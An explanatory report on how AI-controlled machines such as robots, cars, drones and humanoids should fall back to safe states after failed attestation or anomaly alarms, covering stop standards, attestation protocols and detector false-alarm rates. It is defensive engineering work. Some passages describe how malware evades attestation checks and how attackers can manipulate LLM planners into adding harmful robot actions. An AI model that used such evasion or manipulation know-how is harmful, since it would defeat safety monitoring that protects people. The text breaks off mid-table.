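# Safe-stop states for AI-controlled machines after failed attestation or a detected anomaly

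## What is a safe state, and how does it differ between machines?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which computers sense and control a physical process. Factory robots, driverless cars, drones and chemical plants are examples. In a growing number of these systems, the movements are chosen by an AI model, which is software whose behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed as explicit rules. Such a machine needs a condition to fall back to when there is reason to distrust its hardware or software, such as a failed attestation (the device could not give cryptographic evidence that it runs the right software) or an anomaly (its measurements, commands or plans depart from what a model of normal operation predicts).

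A safe state is a condition in which the risk to people and surroundings is acceptably low, though not zero, and the machine can keep it there. A drone hovering on a battery that will be empty in fifteen minutes is not in a safe state, even if it is harmless for now. The fallback is the whole response, from the decision to leave normal operation until the machine reaches the safe state.

In the simplest designs, the failure itself brings about the safe state. On a train with air brakes, pressure in the brake pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. This design is fail-safe, meaning that a failure leads to a safe state, usually by stopping the machine. An airliner in cruise can't stop, so its critical computers have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure, perhaps with reduced functions. A common method is to run the same computation on three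 systems and use the majority result. This costs more, and even a triplicated system still needs a safe state to enter after enough failures.

Security engineers call a system fail-secure if it denies access when it breaks, which can conflict with safety. In a fire, a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can get out, but a fail-secure door stays locked so that nobody can get in. Similarly, if a vehicle fails attestation at speed, refusing all further commands is the secure response but could leave the vehicle without steering.

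A fallback and its aftermath have six steps: detect, decide, stop, hold, diagnose and restart. A sensor, a monitoring program or a person detects that something is wrong. A person or an automated system then decides whether the problem justifies leaving normal operation, and which safe state to aim for. The machine stops, or moves to a place where it can stop. It holds that state, which may mean clamping a brake overnight or pumping coolant for days. Technicians or diagnostic software look for the cause before the machine restarts. Each step can fail independently. An excellent detector is useless if the stop command has to pass through the computer under suspicion, and a machine that stopped cleanly can start moving again if its brakes release when the battery runs down.

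### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power supplied to the actuators, the motors and cylinders that move the machine.

- Category 0 removes the power immediately. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop, because nothing steers the motion while it dies away.
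- Category 1 is a controlled stop. The actuators keep their power while they brake the machine, and lose it once the machine is at rest.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

Category 0 is the safest of the three for many machines, but removing power does not always stop a machine. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for motor drives, explains that a drive without torque coasts to a halt only if no external force works against it, and that removing torque is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. If a hoist loses torque while holding a load, gravity pulls the load down unless a mechanical brake closes.

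The categories also differ in how much of the machine has to work, which matters more than usual when the controller may be compromised. A category 0 stop needs one switch outside the controller. A category 1 stop needs a working drive for the second or so of braking, after which a separate timer can cut the power whatever the controller does. A category 2 stop needs the control system to keep working for as long as the machine must stand still.

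For this last reason, the use of category 2 is restricted. According to *Stop Categories*, ISO 13850 (the emergency-stop standard) and IEC 60204-1 allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, whereas a Canadian standard, CSA C22.2 No. 301, also permits category 2. *Stop Categories* is a weak source because it is an explanatory text reposted on a developers' blog.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

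A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button when they see danger, while the machine's safeguards trigger a protective stop, for instance when somebody walks through a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening). The motors may stop in the same way in both cases. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from an industrial robot's manual, lists separate safety inputs for the two, but either can start a category 0 or 1 stop.

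Safety engineers rank the emergency stop button below automatic safeguards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot cell, built by four Siemens researchers, in which the light curtain and workspace layout are the main means of reducing risk and the emergency stop is a supplement. A button helps only if somebody is watching, recognises the danger and can reach the button in time. On a night shift there may be nobody near the robot, and tampered software may not cause any movement that looks odd.

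Fallbacks after a failed attestation or an anomaly alarm resemble protective stops because no person has to act first. But an anomaly alarm is an inference that may be wrong, unlike a broken light beam, which is a simple physical fact that can trigger a protective stop.

### How far a machine travels before it rests

No moving machine stops where it was when the alarm went off. During the delay *t*, which covers detection, decision and transmission, the machine continues at its speed *v* and covers the distance *vt*. Then it brakes with a constant deceleration *a*. A body that slows from *v* to rest at that rate needs a further *v*²/(2*a*), so the total is

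d = vt + v²/(2a).

A wheeled warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², rolls 0.4 m before the brakes act and 1.0 m afterwards, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and moderate braking at 4 m/s², travels 10 m before the brakes act and 50 m afterwards, so it needs 60 m.

Because the braking term grows with the square of the speed, halving the robot's speed to 1 m/s cuts its total stopping distance to 0.45 m, less than a third of what it was. The delay term grows with detection time. An anomaly detector that takes one second longer, perhaps to avoid a false trip (a fallback triggered when nothing was wrong), adds 20 m to the car's stopping distance. Harder braking shortens the distance, but the load may shift, passengers may fall, and the driver behind has less time to react.

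### Fixed arms and wheeled robots

The classical rules best fit a robot arm on a fixed base. Its joints usually have spring-applied brakes that electric current holds open, so the arm locks in place when it loses power and needs no power to stay there. Stopping mostly costs money, through an interrupted weld, a spoilt workpiece or an idle line, though an abrupt stop from full speed also causes some wear.

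A stopped arm with locked brakes can still be dangerous in two situations. In the first, the arm is holding a load. A vacuum or electromagnetic gripper lets go when its supply fails, so a load such as a car door can fall on someone below even though the arm has stopped correctly. The gripper must either keep its power throughout the stop or be designed to hold the load without power, for example with a spring or a permanent magnet. In the second, a person is caught between the arm and a fixed object. Locked brakes maintain the pressure on the person, so the safe action is to release the brakes or back the arm away. Releasing the brake on a joint that carries weight can make the arm sink further onto the person, so rescuers need to know which joint to free and how to support it.

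A wheeled robot on level ground is nearly as easy to stop safely as the arm. After it brakes, spring-applied brakes hold it in place, even on a ramp. Stopping causes more problems than it does for the arm because the robot may block a fire exit or the only aisle, with other vehicles queuing behind it. A tall load can also tip under hard braking. Propulsion needs no power after the stop, but a warning light and a radio link should stay powered so that people avoid the robot and staff can find it.

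### Cars in a live lane

For automated vehicles, the equivalent of a safe state is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the vehicle reaches through a minimal risk manoeuvre when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The risk is minimal only compared with the other options at that moment, so the stopped vehicle may still be unsafe.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines safe states for privately owned cars. It lists nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including sensor faults, lost radio connections, flash ice and interference by passengers. Stopping on a hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Stopping in a motorway traffic lane usually does not count as safe, because other vehicles approach at high relative speed. Stopping in a lane in town is less critical, since traffic is slower and drivers expect stationary vehicles. The cause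 of the stop also matters, because heavy rain may clear by itself but a failed steering component will not recover.

Moving a car stranded in a lane to the shoulder can be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin note that the remote operator's connection may drop halfway, the defect may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have adapted to a stationary obstacle may be confused when it starts to move. They conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options. Their evidence is structured judgement from five scenarios, which groups of at most eight people worked through in two sessions, and they present their risk rankings as illustrations. Their exercise shows that the dilemma exists, but they do not estimate how often it occurs.

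*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a car that simply brakes to a halt without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop in a good place. The manoeuvre is the car's best fallback but also its most demanding, because it requires perception and a choice of path, which a faulty or compromised driving computer may no longer provide.

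A self-driving car must keep power to its steering, its brakes and some of its road sensors until it is at rest. After it stops, the hazard lights, door locks and link to a remote operator still need power. Stopping can cause a rear-end collision, and robotaxis that halted in the street have blocked the traffic behind them.

### Multirotor drones

A multirotor drone has no wings to glide on and stays in the air only while its motors run, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 50 m lasts 3.2 s and ends at about 31 m/s (113 km/h).

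A drone can stop in the air by hovering, but hovering drains the battery and requires a trustworthy estimate of position. If an attacker has falsified the position signal, a drone that tries to hover can drift, and one that tries to fly home can head somewhere else. Descending straight down requires less information, but the drone must still know its tilt and approximate height, and the ground below may be a field, a lake or a crowd. The safe state is a drone on the ground in a clear place with its rotors stopped. Until then, the motors, motor electronics and tilt sensors must stay powered.

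Cutting the motors in the air can still be right. If a drone no longer obeys its pilot and is flying towards an airport runway or a full stadium, it may do less harm by falling onto empty ground before it gets there. A parachute reduces the harm from the fall if the drone is high enough for it to open and the release does not depend on the flight computer.

### Humanoids

Removing power from a walking humanoid makes it fall. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. Conventional machine safety rests on the assumption that the unpowered state is safe, but a humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand that motors and software have to maintain constantly.

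They found the gap by building the rest of the system to established rules. They set up a 3 m by 1.5 m cell around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, with a light curtain, an emergency stop, a safety-rated controller and a radio link to the robot. They compared this chain with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, which ends in two contactors, the heavy switches that cut the power. The contactor stage has a dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years of continuous operation. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balancing software takes the place of the contactors. It runs on a computer without any safety rating, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

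The team interrupted the robot's communication link in four different ways, three times each, and in every trial the robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 s. Twelve successes in twelve trials are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, which is far from the contactor's figure.

A wheeled robot that brakes harder stops sooner, as long as its tyres grip, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly can tip over. A humanoid with one foot in the air generally has to place that foot before it can stop. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 s for the physical stop alone and put the worst case for the whole response at about 1.1 s, including a normal radio delay of 39 ms. The same budget totals nearly 1.3 s if the stop comes only from the radio watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop after up to 192 ms without a valid message.

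These times determine how far away people have to be. Under ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains and similar devices, the minimum distance is S = KT + C, where K is a person's approach speed (1.6 m/s for walking), T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach through before the curtain reacts. With T = 1.1 s, KT alone is 1.76 m, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, so the two would approach each other faster.

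Whether a stop succeeds depends on the machine's posture and motion when it begins. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines V(x) as the probability that a fixed backup controller, starting from state *x*, brings the robot to a stable stand within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. The safe-stoppable envelope contains every state with V(x) ≥ α, where α is the confidence the designer requires. This envelope is a probabilistic form of the recoverable set, the set of physical states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe.

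V cannot be calculated exactly for a machine with so many joints, so Sun and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it. They start the backup controller from many recorded states in simulation, note whether each stop succeeds, and train the network on the outcomes, with extra samples where it errs most. During operation, the network triggers the stop as soon as its estimate drops below α. If α is 0.95 and the estimate is right, the robot begins to stop while the stop still has about a 95% chance of succeeding. They also ran the monitor on a real G1, but the learned envelope applies only to one backup controller and a known task and environment.

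*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) covers the case where it is already too late to stop upright, and treats the stop command as a choice between attempting to stand and switching to a policy for falling. In simulation, again with a G1, the stop succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states unlike those used in training, and failed from the other 6,500 or so. The estimator that makes the choice wrongly classified as stoppable 3.89% of the states from which the robot could not stop.

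Such results can reduce falls, but they do not close the certification gap. As Ding and colleagues point out about the earlier monitor, a learned confidence value is not a failure rate that an assessor can verify. Three of the four Siemens researchers also co-wrote the monitor paper, so they are acknowledging a limit of their own work. All three projects used the same model of robot.

If the balancing software itself fails attestation, the supposedly safe posture depends on a suspect component. One solution is a posture that needs less balancing. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the body, which shortens any fall. Whether the motors can then be switched off depends on the joints and on what the robot is carrying.

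The safest way to stop a humanoid can change once it is lying on the floor. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a demonstration in Beijing in which a humanoid reportedly lost its remote-control link, fell on its back and kept thrashing its arms and legs while engineers struggled to switch it off. The account rests on videos, and the cause is unknown. Cutting the power would probably have been the safest action once the robot was on its back, because it could no longer lose its balance, although it would have been the wrong action seconds earlier.

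The stop categories do not fit any of this well. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken their robot's halt to category 1, which ends with the power off, but a robot that has to balance keeps its power on. By the definitions above, the halt looks more like category 2, which the main emergency-stop standards exclude. A humanoid that lowers itself to a stable posture and then switches off would fit category 1.

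The missing standard, ISO 25785-1, is in preparation and will apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project is needed because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. ISO lists the document as a Committee Draft at stage 30.20, so the committee is reviewing a text that may still change. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, an interview-based report in Korean, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade association, gives May 2028 as the target for publication and calls that schedule fast.

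China is working on its own rules. Six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) highlights a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed, a robot with the 1.1 s response time travels 0.55 m before it stops. In December 2026, the Chinese industry ministry, MIIT, opened a week of comments on nine proposed mandatory standards, including one for the electrical safety of humanoids (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Another covers mechanical safety, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). So far these are only plans to write standards.

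### Surgical robots and chemical processes

Most surgical robots today reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon at a console, so this paragraph draws on machines with little or no AI control. The instruments enter the patient through small incisions. If the system holds them still after detecting a fault, the patient's breathing still moves tissue against them. An instrument clamping a blood vessel should keep its grip, but one pulling on tissue should release the tension. Automatic withdrawal could tear whatever the tip is holding.

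The safe state for a surgical robot is temporary and includes people. The arms hold still, and staff take over and remove the instruments by hand under camera view. During that time, the camera, light and brakes need power, and staff need a way to open the grip if the motors are dead. Stopping prolongs the anaesthetic and may require a change to open surgery. The effect on the patient depends on when the fault occurs, and is very little before the first cut.

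In a chemical plant the motion that matters is the reaction. Consider a stirred tank in which the reaction gives off heat. With *m* the mass of the contents, *c* their heat capacity and *T* here their temperature,

mc · dT/dt = heat released by the reaction − heat removed by cooling.

Switching off an entire chemical reactor installation stops almost all cooling while the reaction still releases heat. The temperature rises, which speeds up most reactions, and the additional heat raises the temperature further. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and it can burst the vessel. In the safe state, the feed of raw material is closed while cooling and stirring continue, so the pumps, stirrer and temperature sensors must stay powered, if necessary from a backup supply.

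Much of this can still be fail-safe in the old sense if the designer chooses the direction in which each part fails. A spring closes the feed valve when power or air pressure is lost, and another spring opens the cooling-water valve. In a nuclear reactor, control rods that hang from electromagnets drop into the core when the power fails and end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. Stopping a plant is also expensive, since a batch may solidify in the pipes, and restarting it takes the process through temperatures and pressures at which operators have less experience than in steady running.

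### An ordered list of fallbacks

A safe state depends on both the machine and its situation, so "stop" is not a complete instruction for any of these machines. A stopped car is acceptable on a shoulder but badly placed in a motorway lane, and a humanoid needs power while standing but should lose it when lying down. The situation can also change after the stop, and Kröger and Brettin note that a halt on the shoulder may become unsafe as the surrounding traffic changes.

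Designers therefore have to prepare several fallbacks and rank them before anything goes wrong. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) calls on operators of industrial robots to define approved exit states in advance, in case a robot loses its authorisation to act. The table gives one plausible order for each machine, but a risk assessment for a particular site could well change it.

| Machine | Preferred fallback | If that is impossible | Last resort |
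|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Set down the load, stop, remove power | Controlled stop with the load held | Immediate power cut, brakes closed |
| Wheeled robot | Drive to a parking spot clear of exits | Controlled stop on the spot | Immediate power cut, brakes closed |
| Car | Leave the road or reach a parking area | Stop on the shoulder | Stop in the lane with hazard lights |
| Multirotor drone | Fly to a prepared site and land | Land on the nearest clear ground | Cut the motors, with a parachute if fitted |
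| Humanoid | Kneel or sit, then remove power | Balanced stand | Controlled fall, then remove power |
| Surgical robot | Hold still while the surgeon withdraws the instruments | Staff remove the instruments by hand | Change to open surgery |
| Heat-producing reaction | Reduce the feed and run down slowly | Close the feed, full cooling | Add a substance that halts the reaction, or empty the vessel into a safe tank |

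For most of the machines that move, the option in the left-hand column leaves the least risk but requires the most working equipment. A car needs its cameras, planning software and steering to reach a parking area, but little more than its brakes to stop in its lane. With a fault in one camera, it may still be able to reach the parking area. If the driving computer has failed attestation, however, going there may mean handing the most difficult manoeuvre to software that an attacker has altered.

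On a stretch of road with no shoulder and fast traffic, every option on the list may carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the car should then not drive there in automated mode at all, even if it handles the road well when everything works.

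## What does a failed attestation or an anomaly alarm show?

A failed attestation or an anomaly alarm does not by itself show what caused it. Both also occur on healthy machines, and in a large fleet most alarms may be false.

### How attestation works

Attestation takes place between the device and a verifier, the trusted party that judges the evidence. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes the usual exchange as follows.

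1. The verifier sends the device a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The device measures its software by computing a hash, a short number derived from the whole content of the memory. Changing a single bit of the software almost certainly changes the hash.
3. The device combines the hash with the challenge, signs the result with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, and compares the hash with the values it has on file for approved software.

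The challenge stops malware from storing a good answer from before the infection and sending it again later. The secret key and the measuring code also need protection from the rest of the device's software, or malware could sign false evidence. They belong in a root of trust, a small hardware or software component whose correct behaviour the designers have to assume.

Even a valid answer describes the memory only at the moment of measurement, and the software may change a second later. Measuring also takes processor time, so an attacker could keep a device busy by flooding it with requests. Banks and colleagues note that devices can prevent this by checking who sent a request before measuring.

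### Boot checks, memory checks and control-flow attestation

At boot, a device can hash each piece of software before running it. This is the most convenient time to measure because the machine is not yet moving. But a warehouse robot may run for weeks between restarts, and a boot check does not cover anything that happens in between.

A device can also measure its memory while it is running. This works best for program code, which should stay the same. Working data, such as the latest sensor readings, can take too many legitimate values for a verifier to list. *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the device send a copy of the data if it is small, or erase it before the measurement if the verifier does not need it, so that malware cannot hide there.

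Some attacks leave the code unchanged but make the processor run pieces of it in the wrong order. Control-flow attestation addresses these attacks by recording the path the program took. *ISC-FLAT* (Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) describes the method. An analysis tool divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run in sequence, and maps which blocks may follow which. While the program runs, a protected component logs every move between blocks. The device signs the log together with the hash of the code and the verifier's challenge, and the verifier checks the log for moves that the map does not allow. For example, the log would show if an infusion pump's software skipped the dose check and jumped straight to the injection.

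In tests by Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes, keeping this record slowed three small programs by 4.5% to 19.3%, depending on how often they branched. Each log entry took about 491 processor cycles, or 4.5 microseconds, on their 110 MHz microcontroller. The method also misses attacks that corrupt data without changing the program's path. If an attacker raises a stored speed limit, the program may follow the correct path and still drive the robot too fast.

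### What the hash of an AI model proves

The most important file in an AI-controlled machine may be the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs. A matching hash proves that the weights were identical to the approved ones when the device measured them, which rules out a swapped or edited model at that time.

A matching hash does not establish whether the approved model behaves safely. The hash still matches if the model misreads a rare scene or if its developer trained it on data that an attacker had manipulated. The machine's behaviour also depends on things outside the model file, including the camera image, the instructions given to the model and the code that turns its output into motor commands.

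Control-flow attestation reveals little about an AI model's decisions. A typical neural network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications for any camera image, so a safe output and a dangerous one can leave almost identical logs. The studies of path recording in this section all used conventional programs, so their results apply only to the software around an AI model.

### Why attestation fails

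A hash hardly ever mismatches by chance, so a valid signature with an unknown hash shows that the memory differs from every approved version, but not why. A missing response shows much less. The table lists the common causes.

| Cause | What the verifier sees | What the device can find out by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised software | Unknown hash, or no answer | Nothing reliable, unless a protected component does the checking |
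| Update that nobody registered with the verifier | Unknown hash | Its update log and the manufacturer's signature point to an update |
| Memory fault | Unknown hash | Error-detecting memory may reveal the fault |
| Expired key | A signature with an out-of-date certificate | The expiry date, if its clock is right |
| Lost network | No answer | That it has no connection, but often not whether somebody is jamming it |
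| Verifier out of service | Nothing, because it is not running | That other servers reply and the verifier does not |

The right-hand column is reliable only if the component doing the checking is sound. Malware that controls the main processor can falsely report a lost connection or a recent update, so the explanation has to come from the root of trust or from an independent source, such as the network operator's records.

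If a thousand robots in a fleet fail attestation within minutes of an update, an unregistered update is a more likely cause than a thousand separate break-ins. However, an attacker who controls the update server would produce the same pattern.

Most protocols treat a device that does not answer as compromised. Banks and colleagues consider this insufficient for critical infrastructure such as a hospital or a nuclear reactor, where the device has to keep working. The problem is worse in schemes where the device reports on its own schedule. Carpent and colleagues point out that network trouble then causes false alarms, since the device gets no confirmation that its report arrived.

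How much a failed attestation reveals about its cause also depends on how the device records the program's path. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) compares three methods. If the device condenses the whole path into one hash, the verifier can learn that the path was invalid but not where it went wrong. A full log identifies the exact jump. A common compromise is to log the forward jumps in full and condense the returns from subroutines into a hash, so the verifier can tell that some return was corrupted but not which one. A single hash may be enough to justify a stop, but technicians need the full log to find and repair the weakness.

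### Measuring can disturb control

A controller has to read its sensors and correct its motors at fixed times. The main loop of ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot for drones, runs 400 times a second. If attestation runs on the same processor, it competes with the control loop for processor time.

Carpent and colleagues found that the ODROID-XU4, a small single-board computer, takes about 0.9 s to hash 100 MB and about 7 s to hash 1 GB. Their example is a fire alarm that reads its temperature sensor every second. If a fire breaks out just after a 7 s hash has begun, the alarm cannot sound until the hash finishes. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 14 m in that time without a steering correction. Hashing the weights of an AI model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take this board more than a minute and a half, though a robot that can run such a model has a faster computer.

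Letting urgent tasks interrupt the measurement gives malware a chance to move into memory that the device has already measured, or to delete itself and come back later. The device can prevent this by making the memory read-only during the measurement, but then other programs cannot write to it. It can also measure the blocks of memory in a secret random order. Even then, malware that moves optimally has about a 37% chance of escaping a single pass. If the passes are independent, fourteen of them reduce this chance to below one in a million, but require fourteen times as much computation.

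*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a device that measures itself on a schedule and a verifier that collects the results later. The device timestamps each result using a clock that software cannot alter, and authenticates it with a secret key. It can store the results in ordinary memory because malware cannot forge them, and deleting them leaves a suspicious gap. On a 1 GHz board, collecting stored results took 0.015 ms, whereas measuring 10 MB on request took 285.6 ms.

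ERASMUS lets a robot measure itself at a harmless moment, such as while it charges, but the measurement takes just as long. A simple 8 MHz device still needs 7 s for 10 KB of memory. Detection can also be delayed. With a measurement every ten minutes and a collection every hour, malware that stays on the device could go unnoticed for up to 70 minutes, and malware that leaves before the next measurement is not detected at all. Irregular intervals make it harder for malware to time its exit. If urgent work forces the device to abort a measurement, the verifier can't tell from the gap alone whether the cause was legitimate, because malware can also abort measurements or make it look as if urgent work did. Carpent and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs outside information to decide whether each gap was justified.

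Control-flow attestation also conflicts with real-time work. Controllers rely on interrupts, signals that make the processor pause its current task to handle something urgent. Earlier methods either switched interrupts off or assumed that none would occur, because a compromised interrupt routine could redirect the program without leaving a trace in the log. In ISC-FLAT, a protected dispatcher handles each interrupt first. It saves the program's state, locks the relevant memory, lets the urgent routine run, and restores the state before the program continues. If the routine never returns control, the device cannot produce a signed report.

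The dispatcher delayed the start of an urgent routine by 74 processor cycles, about 0.7 microseconds. Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes found that running time, beyond what the path recording added, increased by less than 0.1% at up to 1,000 interrupts a second and by 5% to 6.4% at 70,000. These overheads are small, but the test programs were small too, and a drone's autopilot branches far more often.

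Recording every move the software makes is not feasible on such machines. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 3.1 million moves per second in the software of a flying drone. Recording them all with existing methods added 522% to the running time, which would have stopped the drone from flying. ARI therefore divides the software into isolated compartments and records the full path only inside those the designer marks as critical. It also records every move between compartments and when it happened, because a correct command that arrives late or irregularly can destabilise a drone.

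ARI increased running time by 10.7% under one way of dividing the software and 17.2% under another when the attitude controller, which keeps the drone level, was marked as critical. In flight tests of the slower version, Wang and colleagues found that each of 22 tasks had an average running time within its limit, but occasional overruns remain possible.

ARI is more useful for diagnosing a machine that has already stopped than for deciding whether to stop it, because the verifier often receives the log only after the mission, and checking one hour of flight took up to about ten minutes. Wang and colleagues add that the evidence often cannot show the root cause of a deviation or who was behind it.

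### Comparing predicted with measured motion

Anomaly detection looks at what the machine does, whatever software it runs. Longari, Jannone and colleagues, in *Janus*, apply it to industrial robot arms. For a given movement, physics determines how much torque (turning force) the motors should need:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τₖ.

Here *q* is the set of joint angles, and the dots mark speed and acceleration. *M* describes the arm's inertia, *C* the forces that arise from its rotation, and *g* is gravity. On the right, τ is the torque from the motors and τₖ is the remaining torque, which the model does not account for.

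Janus estimates the unexplained torque with a signal *r*, the residual, which follows ṙ = K(τₖ − r). For a single joint and a constant disturbance that starts at time zero, this gives

r(t) = τₖ(1 − e^(−Kt)).

The residual rises towards the unexplained torque, faster if the gain *K* is larger, and Janus raises an alarm when the residual crosses a threshold. If the threshold is fixed, an unexplained torque twice as large as the threshold triggers the alarm after 0.69/*K*, and one 10% larger than the threshold triggers it after 2.4/*K*. An unexplained torque below the threshold never triggers it. Lowering the threshold catches smaller torques but also causes more false alarms from friction and wear.

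The detector runs in a protected part of the robot's own microcontroller. A timer that other software cannot block starts the check, and readings from the position and current sensors go to the protected part first. One check took 1.408 ms on a development board. If the residual is too large, the controller stops the motors and stays halted until somebody restarts it.

Longari and colleagues tested the detection on a simulated arm with two joints. They tampered with the controller in 14 ways, including wrong settings, distorted sensor readings and altered motor commands, and ran each on four movements. The plain residual caught 47 of the resulting 56 cases, and a version that adds up the residual over the whole movement caught 50. Abrupt changes were easy to detect, often within a tenth of a second, but the plain residual missed five of the eight cases of slow drift. In the worst of these,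 the arm ended up 28 cm off its path without an alarm. Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose little physical danger and mainly threaten the quality of the product. That may be true when the arm is fenced off, but 28 cm is a large error if a person is working next to it.

There were no false alarms, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the team had chosen the thresholds so that none of the normal test movements would cause one. The thresholds also rise during a movement. For the plain residual, the threshold after ten seconds is about fifty times the starting value, so the same deviation may trigger an alarm early in a movement but not later. Torque recordings from a real six-motor arm in normal use stayed far below the thresholds, which is encouraging, but they do not show whether this would hold after a year of wear or with a heavier workpiece.

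Robot engineers already use the same kind of residual to detect collisions and motor failures. A Janus alarm can therefore result from an attack, a collision, a worn gearbox or an unexpected load. Janus also depends on accurate sensor data, and recovering from false data is a separate problem.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Janus checks whether the arm follows its instructions, but treats the high-level controller that issues them as trusted. In an AI-controlled robot, the AI model is usually part of that controller. If the model plans a path through where somebody is standing, the arm may follow it perfectly, and the residual then stays near zero until the collision.

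A different check has to judge the plan itself. Robots increasingly rely on large language models to turn a request like "tidy the kitchen" into a list of actions, and attackers can manipulate the planner into adding harmful ones. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assess the security of the finished plan. Its design addresses two difficulties, which Altaweel and colleagues call dimensionality and history. Roughly, a plan can involve many objects at once, and a step may be dangerous only because of what came before it. For example, switching on a hob is harmless in most plans, but dangerous if the robot has already put a plastic bowl on it.

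Altaweel and colleagues tested the judge on harmless and malicious plans, hiding the harmful behaviour in the malicious ones to varying degrees, and compared several language models in the judge's role. Any error rate from such a test depends on how well the harm was hidden. A judge that catches every obvious attack may miss most of the subtle ones, which real attackers choose. The judge is also a language model, so it may share weaknesses with the planner it checks.

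A plan check can take place before the robot moves, so a false alarm usually causes only a short delay and a new plan, which is less disruptive than a false trip in the middle of a movement.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. A fleet of 1,000 robots that work 16 hours a day and check themselves once a second runs 1,000 × 16 × 3,600 = 57.6 million checks a day. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the fleet has about 58 false alarms a day, or about 21,000 a year.

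Suppose that ten robots a year are really compromised and that the detector catches all ten. The share of alarms that are real is then

10 / (10 + 21,024) ≈ 0.05%,

or about one in 2,100. The figures are invented, but a false alarm rate of one in a million is already ambitious. The normal test runs of Janus comprised at most 4,000 checks. Even if these had been independent, and the thresholds fixed beforehand, 4,000 checks without a false alarm could not rule out a rate 750 times as high as the one assumed here.

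If a technician spends 20 minutes on each alarm, 58 false trips a day take up about 19 hours of work. Technicians who find nothing wrong two thousand times in a row will probably start to clear alarms without checking, and may then clear a real one.

Requiring two alarms in a row helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, which they rarely are. A worn gearbox that trips the detector now will probably trip it again a second later. If false alarms were independent, the fleet would have only one double false alarm in about 48 years. A second piece of evidence helps much more if it comes from a different source, such as a camera that watches the arm from outside or a fresh attestation of the controller.

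In attestation, by contrast, chance mismatches are so rare that false alarms come mainly from problems with updates, keys and networks, many of which better administration can prevent. An operator who registers every update before installing it will see far fewer unknown hashes, so each one will deserve more attention.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Whether an alarm justifies a fallback depends on the probability *p* that it is real, the cost *C* of a needless fallback and the harm *H* that the fallback would prevent if the alarm is real. On average, the fallback is worthwhile if

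pH > (1 − p)C.

In the fleet above, *p* is about one in 2,100, so stopping on a single alarm makes sense only if the harm prevented in a real compromise would be at least about 2,100 times the cost of the stop. If stopping a warehouse robot costs 20 euros in lost work, the stop would have to prevent at least 42,000 euros of harm. The harm from an injury could easily exceed that. Slowing down loses less work than stopping, so weaker evidence can justify it. For a car in a motorway lane, *C* includes the risk of a rear-end collision, so an abrupt stop needs much stronger evidence.

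Which prepared response a machine uses should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the situation. The following grades are one possible scheme.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
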